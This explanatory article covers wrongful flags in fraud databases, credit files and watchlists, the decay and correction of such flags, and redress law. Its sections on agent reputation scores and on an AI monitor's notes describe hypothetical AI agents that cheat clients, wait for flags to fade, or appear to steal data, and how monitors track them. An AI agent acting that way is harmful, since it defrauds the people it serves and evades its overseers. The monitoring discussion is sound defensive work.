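A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. The imaginary bank's detector, with 90% recall and 8% precision, scores only 0.15, because F1 is low whenever recall or precision is low.

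The result depended on how agents chose whom to give work to. When they chose at random, F1 was 1.00. When an agent's chance of getting work was proportional to its score, F1 was 0.94. But when they gave work only to agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, F1 fell to 0.07. If none of the flags were wrong, the system caught about one bad agent in 28.

The strict filter failed because agents with low scores received no more work, so nobody rated them again and the system never gathered enough ratings to confirm the suspicions about them. It could not clear them either, because as old ratings fade, a low score rises towards 0.5 without ever reaching it, and confidence in the score falls too. With a three-day half-life and a fixed cutoff of 0.5, an honest agent that fell below the cutoff because of a few unlucky ratings would be excluded permanently.

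Giving the agent a small amount of work solves this. If an agent received five ratings of 0 three days ago, three perfect ratings now are enough to raise its score above 0.5. An operator could give a suspect agent a few low-risk jobs and check all the results, or use invented jobs if real ones are too dangerous. Similarly, extra screening at an airport provides some evidence about a traveller, which a flying ban does not.

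F1 measures how well the scores identify bad agents, not how much harm those agents do. An agent without work can't harm the agents that exclude it, so a complete ban may still be right for one that could delete a hospital's records. But a lack of further complaints after the ban isn't a sign that the agent is behaving well, or proof that the ban was justified.

Chard and colleagues also simulated slanderers, which rated every other agent 0. They caused almost no false positives while they were a clear minority, but nearly total failure once they approached half of the raters. If honest raters give a good agent 1 and slanderers give it 0, its average after many ratings is the share of raters who are honest. The change is sudden because that average still looks acceptable with 40% slanderers, at 0.6, but reaches the midpoint with 50%. Decay offers little protection because the slanderers can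 keep submitting new ratings. An operator also can't assume that most raters are honest, given the apparent fakes in the blockchain registries.

### Bad actors who wait

When flags decay, a patient swindler can wait for its flag to fade and then cheat again. In the simulations, some agents behaved well at first and then turned bad. Cairn detected 95% of them, and the rest when the simulation ran for longer. But under score-based selection, a detected agent got little work while its bad ratings faded. Other agents then hired it again, and its score dropped only after it had failed again.

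If flags have a fixed three-day half-life, a swindler that cheats five clients at once and then waits nine days will return to a score of about 0.48, almost the same as a newcomer's. It can do this 41 times in a year and cheat 205 clients.

Permanent flags would not stop a swindler that can easily register a new identity. They would work better on people, but they would also make every mistake permanent. The imaginary bank's 999 wrongly flagged customers would carry the flag for life so that the bank could stop 90 fraudsters from trying again.

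A better rule lets a flag's weight fade but keeps a record of the flag, and doubles the half-life after each new confirmed offence. If the swindler again waits three half-lives each time, it waits 9, 18, 36, 72 and then 144 days, so it can cheat only six times in the first year. Cairn already keeps every rating in a permanent log, so it has the information needed for this rule.

Only separate, confirmed offences should count as repeats. An honest customer with unusual spending habits may set off the same false alarm every month. The AI agents in Chen's escape game were already slow to trust a teammate again after one failure, so a longer half-life could shut out a reliable partner for a long time. The record of past flags on a person also needs its own end date.

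### Choosing a half-life

An operator can start by measuring how long past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Suppose 9% of flagged sellers on a marketplace cheat again in the first six months and 5% in the next six, while 1% of ordinary sellers cheat in any six months. The extra risk falls from 8 percentage points to 4, which suggests a half-life of six months. The operator can measure this only if flagged sellers can still trade, at least under supervision.

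The cost of a miss determines how far the risk has to fall before the restriction should end. If p is the chance that a subject will misbehave, M is the cost of a miss and C is the cost of restricting an innocent subject, the restriction is worth keeping while

p > C / (C + M)

Suppose the chance p starts at 50% after a confirmed offence and then decays, and C is £100. In the table, p also starts at 50% for a repeat offender but has twice the half-life.

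| Cost of a miss | The restriction ends when p falls to | After one offence (half-life of 6 months) | After a repeat (half-life of 12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | 25% | 6 months | 12 months |
| £900 | 10% | 14 months | 28 months |
| £9,900 | 1% | 34 months | 68 months |

Raising the cost of a miss 11-fold, from £900 to £9,900, makes the restriction only about two and a half times as long. Severity therefore justifies a longer flag, but rarely a permanent one. Repeat offending affects the length more directly, because it shows that the risk fades more slowly than the operator had assumed.

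Recipients with different costs can use the same decaying score and choose their own cutoffs. A marketplace that handles medical records might avoid a seller for years after a phone-case shop starts accepting it again. If everyone has to use the same cutoff, the half-life must depend on severity instead. With a starting score of 100 and a cutoff of 25, a flag lasts two half-lives, so the half-life needs to be 7 months for the £900 case and 17 months for the £9,900 case.

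These calculations apply to flags that were correct when raised. If an investigation shows that a flag was wrong from the start, its weight should drop to zero that day.

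## Correcting every copy of a wrong flag

When Helen Marsh's bank deleted its flag, the second bank kept its copy, and the insurer and the screening firm kept marks that nobody had connected with the car sale. Clearing her completely would have taken six steps.

| Step | In Marsh's case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the source | The first bank deletes its flag and records why | Every new lookup returns the wrong flag |
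| Find every recipient | The shared database lists who looked up or downloaded her entry | Nobody knows whom to tell |
| Send the correction | The second bank deletes its copy | The copy goes on counting against her |
| Withdraw derived flags | The insurer works out her risk group again and tells the screening firm | The landlord still sees "high risk" |
| Reopen decisions | The phone company invites her to apply again | She still has no contract |
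| Block the flag's return | Each system rejects any new flag about the same payment | The next update can restore it |

The block should be switched on first, even though it comes last in the table. Otherwise, if the first bank deletes its flag on Monday and another member uploads an old list that night, the flag could be back by Tuesday.

The database can find the recipients only if someone started a log before the mistake. A log of lookups shows exactly who saw Marsh's entry. Because a log of downloads shows only that the second bank took the whole list, the database has to send the withdrawal to every firm that downloaded it, including those that never used her entry.

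Reopening decisions takes the most staff time, which may be one reason banks rarely do it. A recipient can make the work manageable by storing the flag's reference number with each decision it affected, so that the software can list those decisions when a withdrawal arrives. Some of them can no longer be reversed. Another tenant may already have the flat, for example, but the landlord can still consider Marsh for the next one.

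### Missing one copy in ten

Ten systems that each process deletions correctly 95% of the time all succeed in only about 60% of cases. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all ten end up clean falls to

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

On average only one copy survives, but one may be enough to cost the subject a mortgage.

If the originator checks which copies survived the first attempt and tries those again, each copy is then clean with a probability of 99%, and all ten are clean 90% of the time. A third attempt raises the chance that all ten are clean to 99%. These figures assume that the failures are accidents, such as lost messages. A recipient whose software can't handle deletions will fail every time, so somebody should phone the recipient after the second failure. The originator should also check by searching for the subject as an ordinary user would, because a receipt shows only that the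 message arrived. The judge in Rahinah Ibrahim's case went further and made officials swear that they had corrected their records.

### How a deleted entry comes back

A copy that one round of corrections misses can also put the flag back into systems that had removed it. *Proximus (Public electronic directories)*, a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a phone directory entry that returned from its original supplier. A customer of the operator Telenet asked Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company that publishes directories, to keep his details out of its own directories and other firms'. Proximus changed his status, but Telenet then sent an update that didn't mark his details as confidential. Proximus's software processed the update automatically and put his details back in the directories.

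The Belgian data protection authority fined Proximus €20,000. When Proximus appealed, the Court of Justice held that a company in its position must pass on a request to remove a phone listing, both to the firms it gave the data to and to the operator that supplied it. The case concerned a phone listing rather than a flag, but a fraud database would fail in the same way if it corrected its own copy and did not have the source corrected.

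When many systems exchange flags, a wrong one can behave like an infection that people catch more than once. Suppose each system has k exchange partners. Each week, a clean system has a chance b of copying the flag from any given partner that has it, and a system with the flag has a chance m of removing it. If x is the share of systems that have the flag, new copies and removals balance when

kbx(1 − x) = mx

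which gives

x = 1 − m/(kb)

The flag persists if kb is greater than m, and otherwise dies out. With six partners, a 5% chance of re-copying and a 20% chance of correction, kb is 0.3 and the flag settles in

1 − 0.2/0.3 = 1/3

of the systems. In a group of 60, that means 20 systems with the flag. Each week four of them remove it and four clean ones copy it back. The staff who remove those four flags are doing their jobs, and the total never falls.

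| Change to the exchange | Share of systems that have the flag in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Raise the weekly chance of correction from 20% to 25% | 17% |
| Raise it to 40% | 0% |
| Halve the chance of re-copying | 0% |
| Halve the number of partners | 0% |
| A quarter of systems permanently block the flag | 8% |
| Half of systems permanently block the flag | 0% |

Like vaccination, blocking the flag in one system also protects that system's partners, so the flag dies out here once more than a third of the systems block it.

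The rates are invented, and the formula is an approximation. It treats all systems as alike and assumes that the partners of a system with the flag are no more likely than other systems to have it. A system with the flag probably got it from one of its six partners, which leaves fewer to pass it to, so the true share would be somewhat below a third. A central database that supplies every system has the opposite effect and can keep a flag circulating when the average system would not. In a small group, the flag will eventually disappear by chance, though that may take a long time. The formula also assumes that corrections are spread evenly over time, but an originator that sends every correction on the same day and checks the results can eliminate the flag at once.

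A system that erases every trace of a flag can't recognise a copy that returns. Database engineers solve this with a *tombstone*, a marker left in place of a deleted record. For a flag, the tombstone needs a reference to the original event and the date of the withdrawal, but not the accusation. It should match copies by the event rather than the flag's number, since a returning copy may have a new number. It also has to last as long as any copy might, including those in backups, because restoring a backup also restores any withdrawn flags it contains.

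### A border system with no way to report mistakes

The correction rate m depends on whether staff who notice a mistake can get it fixed. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a notice from the UK's data protection regulator, describes a system that went live without any route for doing so. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office, the ministry in charge of the border, replaced its border control platform with Helios, a federated system that draws on records owned by other bodies. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected mistakes in real time. Helios users couldn't amend records themselves and had to report mistakes to the owner of the source data.

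The Home Office had not set up a dedicated way to make those reports. It had also told staff to leave personal information out of them. The ICO found that this made it "virtually impossible" to tell whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the team that had corrected the old system, but that team could no longer change the records. Other staff may not have reported mistakes because they didn't know how.

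According to the ICO, the Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system for border officers on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, officers had raised more than 6,500 incidents, and around 5,000 incorrect records had been removed. If each removal resolved one incident, about three in four reports were justified. This share doesn't give the error rate of the whole system, because officers report records they have reason to doubt. The ICO says inaccurate information led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks, but doesn't say how many.

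Correcting records at the source was a sound idea because it prevents updates from overwriting local corrections, as happened at Proximus. But an officer dealing with a wrongly flagged traveller needs a remedy that day, so a federated system should let the officer suspend the record locally while the report goes to the record's owner. Staff could identify the record by a reference number that means nothing to outsiders, which would let the owner find it while keeping personal details out of the report.

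### What the law requires

Under the U.S. Code, a lender that finds it has reported something inaccurate to a credit bureau must promptly send the bureau a correction and must not report the inaccurate version again. The FTC's *Notice To Furnishers*, an official summary of these duties, adds that the correction must go to every bureau that received the information. The national bureaus must also run an automated system that lets lenders report errors found in one bureau's files to the others.

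The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets the conditions for *reinsertion*, the return of a deleted item to a credit file. If a bureau deletes an item after a borrower disputes it, the bureau may put it back only if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must then tell the borrower within five business days, name the lender, and explain the right to add a statement to the file. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing in any other way. Lenders have a similar duty not to resubmit items that a bureau has blocked because of identity theft. The section of the *Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* on this problem is headed "Prevention of repollution of consumer reports".

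These rules have gaps. The certificate and the letter apply only to items deleted after a dispute. If a lender corrects a mistake on its own initiative and then accidentally sends last month's file again, it breaks its duty not to repeat the error, but the borrower gets no letter. The certificate also comes from the firm that made the mistake, and it adds nothing if the firm checked the item only against its own computer system, which probably caused the error. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019), a report from a US consumer advocacy group, repeats the group's earlier finding that lenders often checked disputed items this way.

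The correction process is weakest for businesses that have already received the wrong report. The bureau tells them about a deletion only if the borrower asks and names them. The borrower can name businesses that received a report in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for employment purposes. A borrower who doesn't know which businesses saw the report can't make full use of this right.

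Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell each recipient of that data, whether or not the person asks. The UK has the same wording in *Rights of the data subject*. The organisation need not tell a recipient if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A sensible reading of "disproportionate" weighs the effort against the harm, so a firm might not notify recipients about a misspelt street name but should go to a lot of trouble to correct a false accusation of fraud. Unfortunately, a firm that kept no log of recipients can say that it is impossible to contact them.

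People can also ask who received their data. In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), an Austrian man asked the postal company this, and it named only types of customer, such as advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties. The Court of Justice held that he had a right to know the recipients' identities, unless it was impossible to identify them or the company could show that his request was manifestly unfounded or excessive. The court reasoned that he needed this information to use his other rights, including the right to have data corrected. With a list of recipients, Marsh could have written to the second bank herself.

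Article 19 also applies while a dispute is unresolved. A person who contests the accuracy of a record can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. The organisation must tell recipients about the restriction too, which lets them pause before refusing somebody.

Each organisation's duty to notify covers only those it supplied, so a correction has to pass along the same chain as the flag. In Marsh's case, the database's operator would notify the insurer, but the screening firm would learn of the mistake only if the insurer changed its own "high risk" mark and passed the change on. Article 19 doesn't specify how the insurer should work out which of its marks came from the flag.

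### Deleting a flag or adding an exception

When a flag is sound but keeps matching the wrong person, the right remedy is a *standing exception*, which protects the innocent traveller without deleting the watchlist entry. The border agency's override records and TSA's Cleared List are both exceptions of this kind. According to GAO, the border agency acts when the Threat Screening Center reports a misidentification, and TSA acts when the government's redress programme for travellers reports one.

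| | Deletion | Standing exception |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | The flag is wrong | The flag is right but matches an innocent person |
| Later updates | They can restore the flag unless something blocks it | They leave the exception in place if the system stores it separately |
| Who benefits from it | The subject, wherever a recipient processes the deletion | The subject, but only where a system checks the exception |
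| What the subject has to do | Nothing, if it works | Possibly give a reference number each time |
| Main risk | A forgotten copy | An exception that outlives its reasons |

An override at the border doesn't help with a bank or a courier, which is a serious weakness for people whose names resemble a flagged one. DHL asked Sean Byrne for his passport twice, which suggests it saved no exception after the first check.

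An exception should record that a traveller is not the person in a particular entry. A broader note that the traveller is safe would still protect him if an agency later had good reason to list him, whereas the narrower exception doesn't affect new entries. Staff can also use it to see what to recheck when somebody changes the name or birth date in the old entry. Operators may be tempted to add an exception when the flag itself is wrong, because this is quicker than finding all the copies. But that only gets one person through one checkpoint and leaves the flag in force everywhere else.

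### Withdrawing what rested on the flag

Derived flags are hard to withdraw because somebody has to know what each one is based on. In the 1970s, AI researchers found a way to track this. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces it to a master's thesis that Jon Doyle wrote at MIT in 1978 and published the next year. Doyle's *truth maintenance system* is a separate module that records a program's conclusions and the reasons for them. Each reason can have two lists, and the conclusion holds if the program accepts everything on the first list and nothing on the second.

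Doyle explains in a later paper that a program can trace the consequences of a change if it records what it used to compute each result. Suppose that one such system covered all the firms in Marsh's story, and that she had also paid her insurer late twice. The table shows what happens when her sale papers arrive.

| Conclusion | Accepted because of | Provided there is no | After the sale papers arrive |
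|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh received stolen money | The payment and the theft report | | Stands |
| Marsh is a suspected fraudster | She received stolen money | Innocent explanation | Falls |
| The second bank's flag | The first bank's flag | | Falls |
| The insurer's "high risk" mark | The first bank's flag | | Falls |
| The insurer's "late payer" mark | Two late payments | | Stands |
| The screening firm's "high risk" mark | The insurer's "high risk" mark | | Falls |

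Nobody has to search for the insurer's mark, because the system follows the links to it. The system also leaves unchanged anything that doesn't depend on the mistake. If the late payments alone had justified "high risk", that mark would have survived too.

Flags that support each other need special care. The second bank may have flagged Marsh because of the first bank's flag, and the first bank may then have cited the second bank's flag at its yearly review. If the theft report turns out to be false, each flag still has a reason on file but no evidence behind it. A truth maintenance system can handle this by suspending everything that depended on the withdrawn item, then restoring only what the remaining evidence supports, so both flags would stay suspended.

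A variant that Johan de Kleer published in 1986 suits flags that are still in dispute. *PACMI* (2026) summarises it as a system that labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so it can keep several versions of events at once. A bank could see which of its decisions would change if a contested flag proved wrong, and delay those until it knew whether the flag was right.

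Withdrawing a flag is also different from declaring the subject innocent. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) draws on the theory of belief revision, in which *contraction* removes a belief without asserting its opposite. If the imaginary bank withdraws a flag because it has lost the evidence, the estimate for the customer returns to the base rate of 1 in 1,000. Marsh's sale papers, however, are evidence in her favour, so the bank should keep them in case another system flags the same payment.

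### An AI monitor's notes

AI monitors that keep notes between cases build up derived flags of their own. Suppose a monitor at the coding company writes four notes:

1. Agent 412 sent a file to an unfamiliar address.
2. Agent 412 is probably stealing data.
3. Agent 87 has the same instructions as agent 412 and needs closer checks.
4. Two agents on this team have behaved suspiciously.

The company then discovers that the address belongs to its new backup server. Note 1 is still true and should stay as a record of what happened. Notes 2 and 3 are now unsupported. Note 4 is the most dangerous because it doesn't mention the file or either agent, so a search for "412" won't find it.

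*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) points out that this problem can occur without an attacker or a false entry, since every record is accurate until something else changes. Its system, Tether, uses an AI model to extract the reasons for each memory from the agent's conversations. *PACMI* similarly uses an AI model, within fixed rules, to judge how new evidence affects stored memories. Doyle's programs had explicit links to follow, but notes in ordinary language often don't state the reasons behind them, so a model has to infer them.

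An inferred link can be missing or wrong. If the model records each link correctly 95% of the time and a conclusion is three links away from the withdrawn flag, the withdrawal reaches it only 86% of the time. A good result on a general test of AI memory is weak evidence that a system can handle this, because, according to *PACMI*, existing tests cover skills such as recall, updating and forgetting, but none measures whether a system can find the later memories that stale evidence has affected.

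It is safer for ordinary software to log every item in the monitor's input when it writes each note. Many of those items will have made no difference, so the company shouldn't delete every note written with the withdrawn flag in the input. It can rerun the monitor on those cases without the flag and keep the notes that come out the same. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* likewise tests models on cases where losing some evidence should change the answer and cases where it shouldn't.

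The old flag should be removed from the notes the monitor works from, while the full history stays in a log for human investigators. Leaving the flag in the notes with an instruction to ignore it would be easier but less reliable, since AI judges don't always obey such instructions.

If the company has trained a detector on its past flags, cleaning up the notes won't change what the detector has learned. The company needs to find the training data that includes the withdrawn flag, remove the flag, and test the detector on harmless backups before deciding whether to retrain it. Otherwise the detector may flag the next agent that saves a file to the backup server. A tombstone for the old flag wouldn't stop this, because the new flag would be about a different event.

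## Contesting a flag

Helen Marsh's bank deleted its flag because it happened to see the sale papers for her car. Most people who are wrongly flagged have to persuade someone to review the flag. A challenge has a real chance of succeeding only if it meets six conditions.

| Condition | What the subject needs | How the challenge fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that the flag exists | Mr R could not dispute his fraud marker until his bank told him it was closing his account |
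| Reasons | To know what they are supposed to have done | Marsh would not guess that a car sale is the problem |
| Evidence | To see what the accusation rests on, or a fair summary | She can deny it but can't show where it goes wrong |
| A fresh reviewer | A decision by someone who did not raise the flag and can overturn it | The originator checks its record against the same record |
| A deadline | An answer by a fixed date | The flat goes to somebody else while she waits |
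| A remedy that reaches recipients | Correction of every copy | She wins, and the next firm refuses her anyway |

If one condition is missing, the others can be useless. For example, an independent reviewer with a strict deadline will still confirm a wrong flag if the subject doesn't know what to rebut. The reviewer should also form a view of the evidence before reading the first verdict.

### Complaints about the watchlist

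Travellers who have trouble at a US airport or border can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA runs. If a complaint concerns the watchlist, it goes to the Threat Screening Center, whose redress office asks the agencies responsible for the listing for current information. The Center then keeps, changes or removes the entry, and the traveller receives a letter. The letter may say that agencies have made any necessary changes, and may include a seven-digit number to quote when booking flights, but it doesn't normally reveal whether the traveller was on the list.

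GAO counted roughly 20,000 complaints from US persons between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. The rest had other causes, such as random selection for extra screening.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
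| Misidentified, and never on the list | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

Complaining helps some people. Of the 268 complainants who were on the list, 97 (36%) came off it or moved down. The other 171 kept the same status. Some of them may be dangerous, and others may have lost because they didn't know which fact would have cleared them.

### Latif and Fikre

People on the No Fly List now have a better way to contest their listing because some of them sued. Previously, even someone an airline had turned away got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied the listing. Thirteen Americans challenged this process in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), and Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, ruled that it violated their constitutional right to due process. She weighed what they stood to lose, how likely the process was to make mistakes, and how much a better one would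 burden the government. She found that being unable to fly was a serious loss, and that mistakes were likely because the government needed only reasonable suspicion and considered a one-sided record. She accepted that national security mattered greatly, but thought the government could protect it and still disclose its reasons. It could write an unclassified summary of them or show the secret ones to a lawyer with security clearance.

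The government then added two stages for US persons on the No Fly List. After filing an ordinary complaint, they can ask the government to confirm that they are on the list and, where possible, to give its reasons. They can reply with evidence and then appeal to the head of TSA, who may remove them, move them to a less restrictive list, keep them on the No Fly List, or send the case back to the Screening Center. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit accepted the new process for the plaintiffs who were still on the list, although the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence from them.

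Few people use the extra stages. GAO found nine requests for more information in almost 22 months. One of the nine people moved to a lower list, and the other eight cases were still open at the end of the period. One person appealed to the head of TSA and stayed on the list.

*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned a flag that the government had removed without explaining why. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents had told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help him get off it if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused and later sued. In 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide. An official declared that Fikre would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information".

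In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let Yonas Fikre continue his lawsuit over being placed on the No Fly List, even though the government had since removed him. The government had declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had, but this did not rule out listing him again if he did similar things in future, such as attending a particular mosque or refusing to become an informant. The justices did not decide whether the original listing was lawful, but the ruling makes it harder for an agency to end a lawsuit by withdrawing a flag while keeping the option to restore it.

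| Condition | Watchlist in general | No Fly List, for US persons |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | Yes, if they ask after an airline refuses to board them |
| Reasons | No | Where the government considers it possible |
| Evidence | No | No right to see the underlying intelligence |
| A fresh reviewer | Partly: the Center that accepted the nomination reviews it | Partly: the head of TSA can decide but may send the case back to the Center |
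| A deadline | No overall deadline | No overall deadline |
| A remedy that reaches recipients | The Center changes its entry, and other agencies must update theirs | The same |

A lawsuit can speed up a review. If a person who has complained to DHS TRIP also sues, the Center's informal policy gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any updates that might affect the person's status. The Center can evidently ask agencies to meet a deadline, so there is little reason to do so only for people who can afford a lawyer. GAO recommended overall time limits for all watchlist complaints, but this was among the 23 of its 24 recommendations that the agencies had not carried out by August 2025.

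### How much secrecy the list needs

The government argues that confirming a listing could warn the suspect and expose the investigation's sources and methods. Sending confirmation letters only to people who are not on the list would create the same problem, because anyone who didn't get one would know they were listed. A terrorist group could have all its members complain and then send the ones who got letters on its next operation.

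Critics reply that someone an airline has refused to board already has a good idea of the reason, so confirming it reveals little. In a closely related situation, when TSA refuses a transport worker a security credential, it may send a letter that summarises the damaging information without confirming whether the worker is on the watchlist.

There is therefore a strong case for keeping an informant's identity secret and for not alerting people who don't yet know they are suspected. The case for withholding the general accusation from someone who has already missed a flight because of a flag is much weaker. Where even a summary would be dangerous, a lawyer with security clearance could examine the evidence and argue for removing the flag. British courts use such "special advocates" in some national security cases, though the advocates generally can't discuss the secret evidence with the people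 they represent.

### A credit dispute from start to finish

Borrowers are in a much better position because they can read their own credit files. A US credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and it must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. But the person who checks the item usually works for the lender that reported it and may never see the borrower's evidence.

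The credit bureaus send disputes to lenders through e-OSCAR, a web-based system developed by Equifax, Experian, TransUnion and a smaller bureau, Innovis. The Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006) describes each step. *Automated Injustice* (Wu, 2009), a critical account by a consumer lawyer, includes the case of Michael Karmolinski, who had paid off a credit card debt in 2002. Citibank, which had taken over the card company, still reported that he owed money.

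| Step | What normally happened | What happened to Karmolinski in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower writes to the bureau | The bureau must consider all relevant information | He sent TransUnion a copy of his final cheque, and later a debt collector's letter confirming that he had paid |
| The bureau reduces the dispute to a code | A clerk chose one or two of 26 codes, such as "Not his/hers", and sometimes added a short comment | The second form said "Claims company will change. Verify all account information" |
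| The form goes to the lender | The lender usually received no documents | Citibank saw neither the cheque nor the letter |
| The lender investigates | It often compared the form with its own computer records | Citibank confirmed the debt both times |
| The bureau reports the result | It usually accepted the lender's answer | The debt stayed on his file until a few weeks after he sued |

TransUnion had rejected the letter because it was over a year old and came from the collector, not from Citibank. Wu also describes June Betts, whom a debt collector had sued over a towing bill. Betts won, but the collector kept confirming the debt to Equifax and raised the amount from $488 to $829.

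These cases are about twenty years old, and e-OSCAR has been able to carry borrowers' documents since 2013. But in *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (June 2026), the National Consumer Law Center accuses the bureaus of still doing little more than uploading the dispute, sending a code and accepting the reply. ProPublica (2026) reports that Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her file, and her credit score fell by about 85 points. All three big bureaus told her they had verified that the debt was hers. She sent another dispute with a letter from the loan's manager saying she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute came from her.

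### The bureaus' case for standard forms

In 2021, the credit bureau TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items. If they had divided the items equally and checked each one by hand, each worker would have had to handle about 890 a day, or one every half-minute. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff.

A standard form lets thousands of lenders receive disputes in the same format, and e-OSCAR also passes their corrections to the other national bureaus. The lender has the account records, which the bureau lacks. In 2006, most lenders who commented to the government said the forms usually gave them enough information, although some said that 30–40% of disputes arrived with a catch-all code such as "other". TransUnion said that most disputes came without any documents. It also estimated that credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge bad marks,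 generated 12–20% of disputes. Some of those companies send forged letters.

A code is a sensible way to direct a dispute to the right department, and it does little harm when the borrower has sent no evidence, but it is a poor substitute for a document such as a cheque or a court judgment. A bureau could process simple disputes automatically and have a person read the ones with documents. The bureaus already sorted disputes in the 2000s, when, according to Wu, they sent those from politicians and celebrities to senior staff. At about the same time, Equifax was paying a contractor 57 cents for each ordinary dispute letter.

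By 2026 the bureaus also faced less outside pressure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, forwards complaints to them and publishes how they respond. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of these complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's share had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax had signed a legally binding agreement to improve its investigations, and its share did not fall in the same way.

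The bureaus blame credit repair companies for flooding the system with complaints. A flood of complaints could explain TransUnion's figures but not Experian's. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). If Experian's complaints also doubled and every additional one was baseless, the share it resolved in the consumer's favour should have fallen from 20% to about 10%, but it fell below 1%.

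The CFPB alleges in a lawsuit that Experian routinely forwarded disputes and adopted the answers of lenders it had reason to distrust, according to the regulator's case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. Experian denies the allegations, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in 2026. The CFPB has kept this lawsuit but dropped six other enforcement cases on credit reporting, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

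### Who has to prove it

When nobody can establish whether a flag is right, whoever has the burden of proof loses. In a dispute over her ex-husband's debt, the credit card company MBNA told Linda Johnson that "it's your burden to prove you do not" owe the money. MBNA no longer had the application form that would have shown whether she had signed for the account.

US law seems to put the burden of verifying a disputed item on the company that supplied it, known as the furnisher. In *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit explained that a furnisher must change, delete or permanently block a disputed item it cannot verify after a reasonable investigation. But the court held that a consumer who sues must point to an error that is "objectively and readily verifiable".

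Other appeals courts have adopted that test, most recently the Tenth Circuit in July 2026. Robbin Ward told a debt collector that his daughter had stolen his identity by using his driving licence and Social Security card. A jury awarded him $500,000. *Tenth Circuit Adopts Objectively and Readily Verifiable Standard for FCRA Furnisher Inaccuracy* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) reports that the appeals court reversed the verdict and joined the Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits. In the opinion, published by FindLaw, the judges reasoned that the alleged error depended on whether Ward was telling the truth, while the records available to the collector suggested that he was connected to the debt.

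Ward argued that the collector had to correct his file if it couldn't verify the debt. According to the law firm Phelps Dunbar, the court replied that this duty arises only once a company has decided that further investigation would be pointless. Companies have little reason to make that decision.

Some consumers have lost in court despite having much better evidence than their own word. Orrick's *Court dismisses FCRA claims, finds signature dispute not ‘readily verifiable’* (2026) describes a South Carolina man who said a car dealer had forged his signature. He sent the bureaus his driving licence and a handwriting expert's report, but a judge still dismissed his claims. The National Consumer Law Center cites a Florida case in which the thief had pleaded guilty, yet the court did not hold the bureau or the card company responsible.

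Consumer Attorneys' *FCRA Investigations and the Fourth Circuit* proposes a narrower reading. A consumer would need to show only that a company could check this kind of information by ordinary means, such as reviewing its records. If the company investigated and couldn't verify the item, it would have to stop reporting it.

The better rule depends on how often the borrower is right. Suppose 50 disputes remain unresolved after an investigation, and the borrower is right in 20 of them. A false default costs a borrower $3,000 in extra interest, and deleting a true default costs lenders $1,000.

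| Genuine disputes among the 50 | Cost of keeping every item | Cost of deleting every item | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $60,000 | $30,000 | Delete |
| 5 | $15,000 | $45,000 | Keep |

If companies had to delete every debt they couldn't verify, dishonest borrowers would dispute more true debts, and a smaller share of disputes would be genuine. The bureaus are right to worry about this, and it justifies asking a borrower for some evidence, but not for conclusive proof. Once a borrower produces a handwriting report or a letter from the loan's manager, the company should have to prove the debt or delete it, even if the originator has thrown away its evidence.

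### When a score counts as a decision

A subject can also lose a challenge because the originator and the recipient blame each other, as nearly happened to Mr R over Principality's fraud marker. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar gap in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit reference agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but kept the details of the calculation secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

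Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people generally have a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually ask for human review, give their side and contest the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

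In February 2025 the court added that people in this position are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system actually used their data. The case concerned a woman in Austria whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract.

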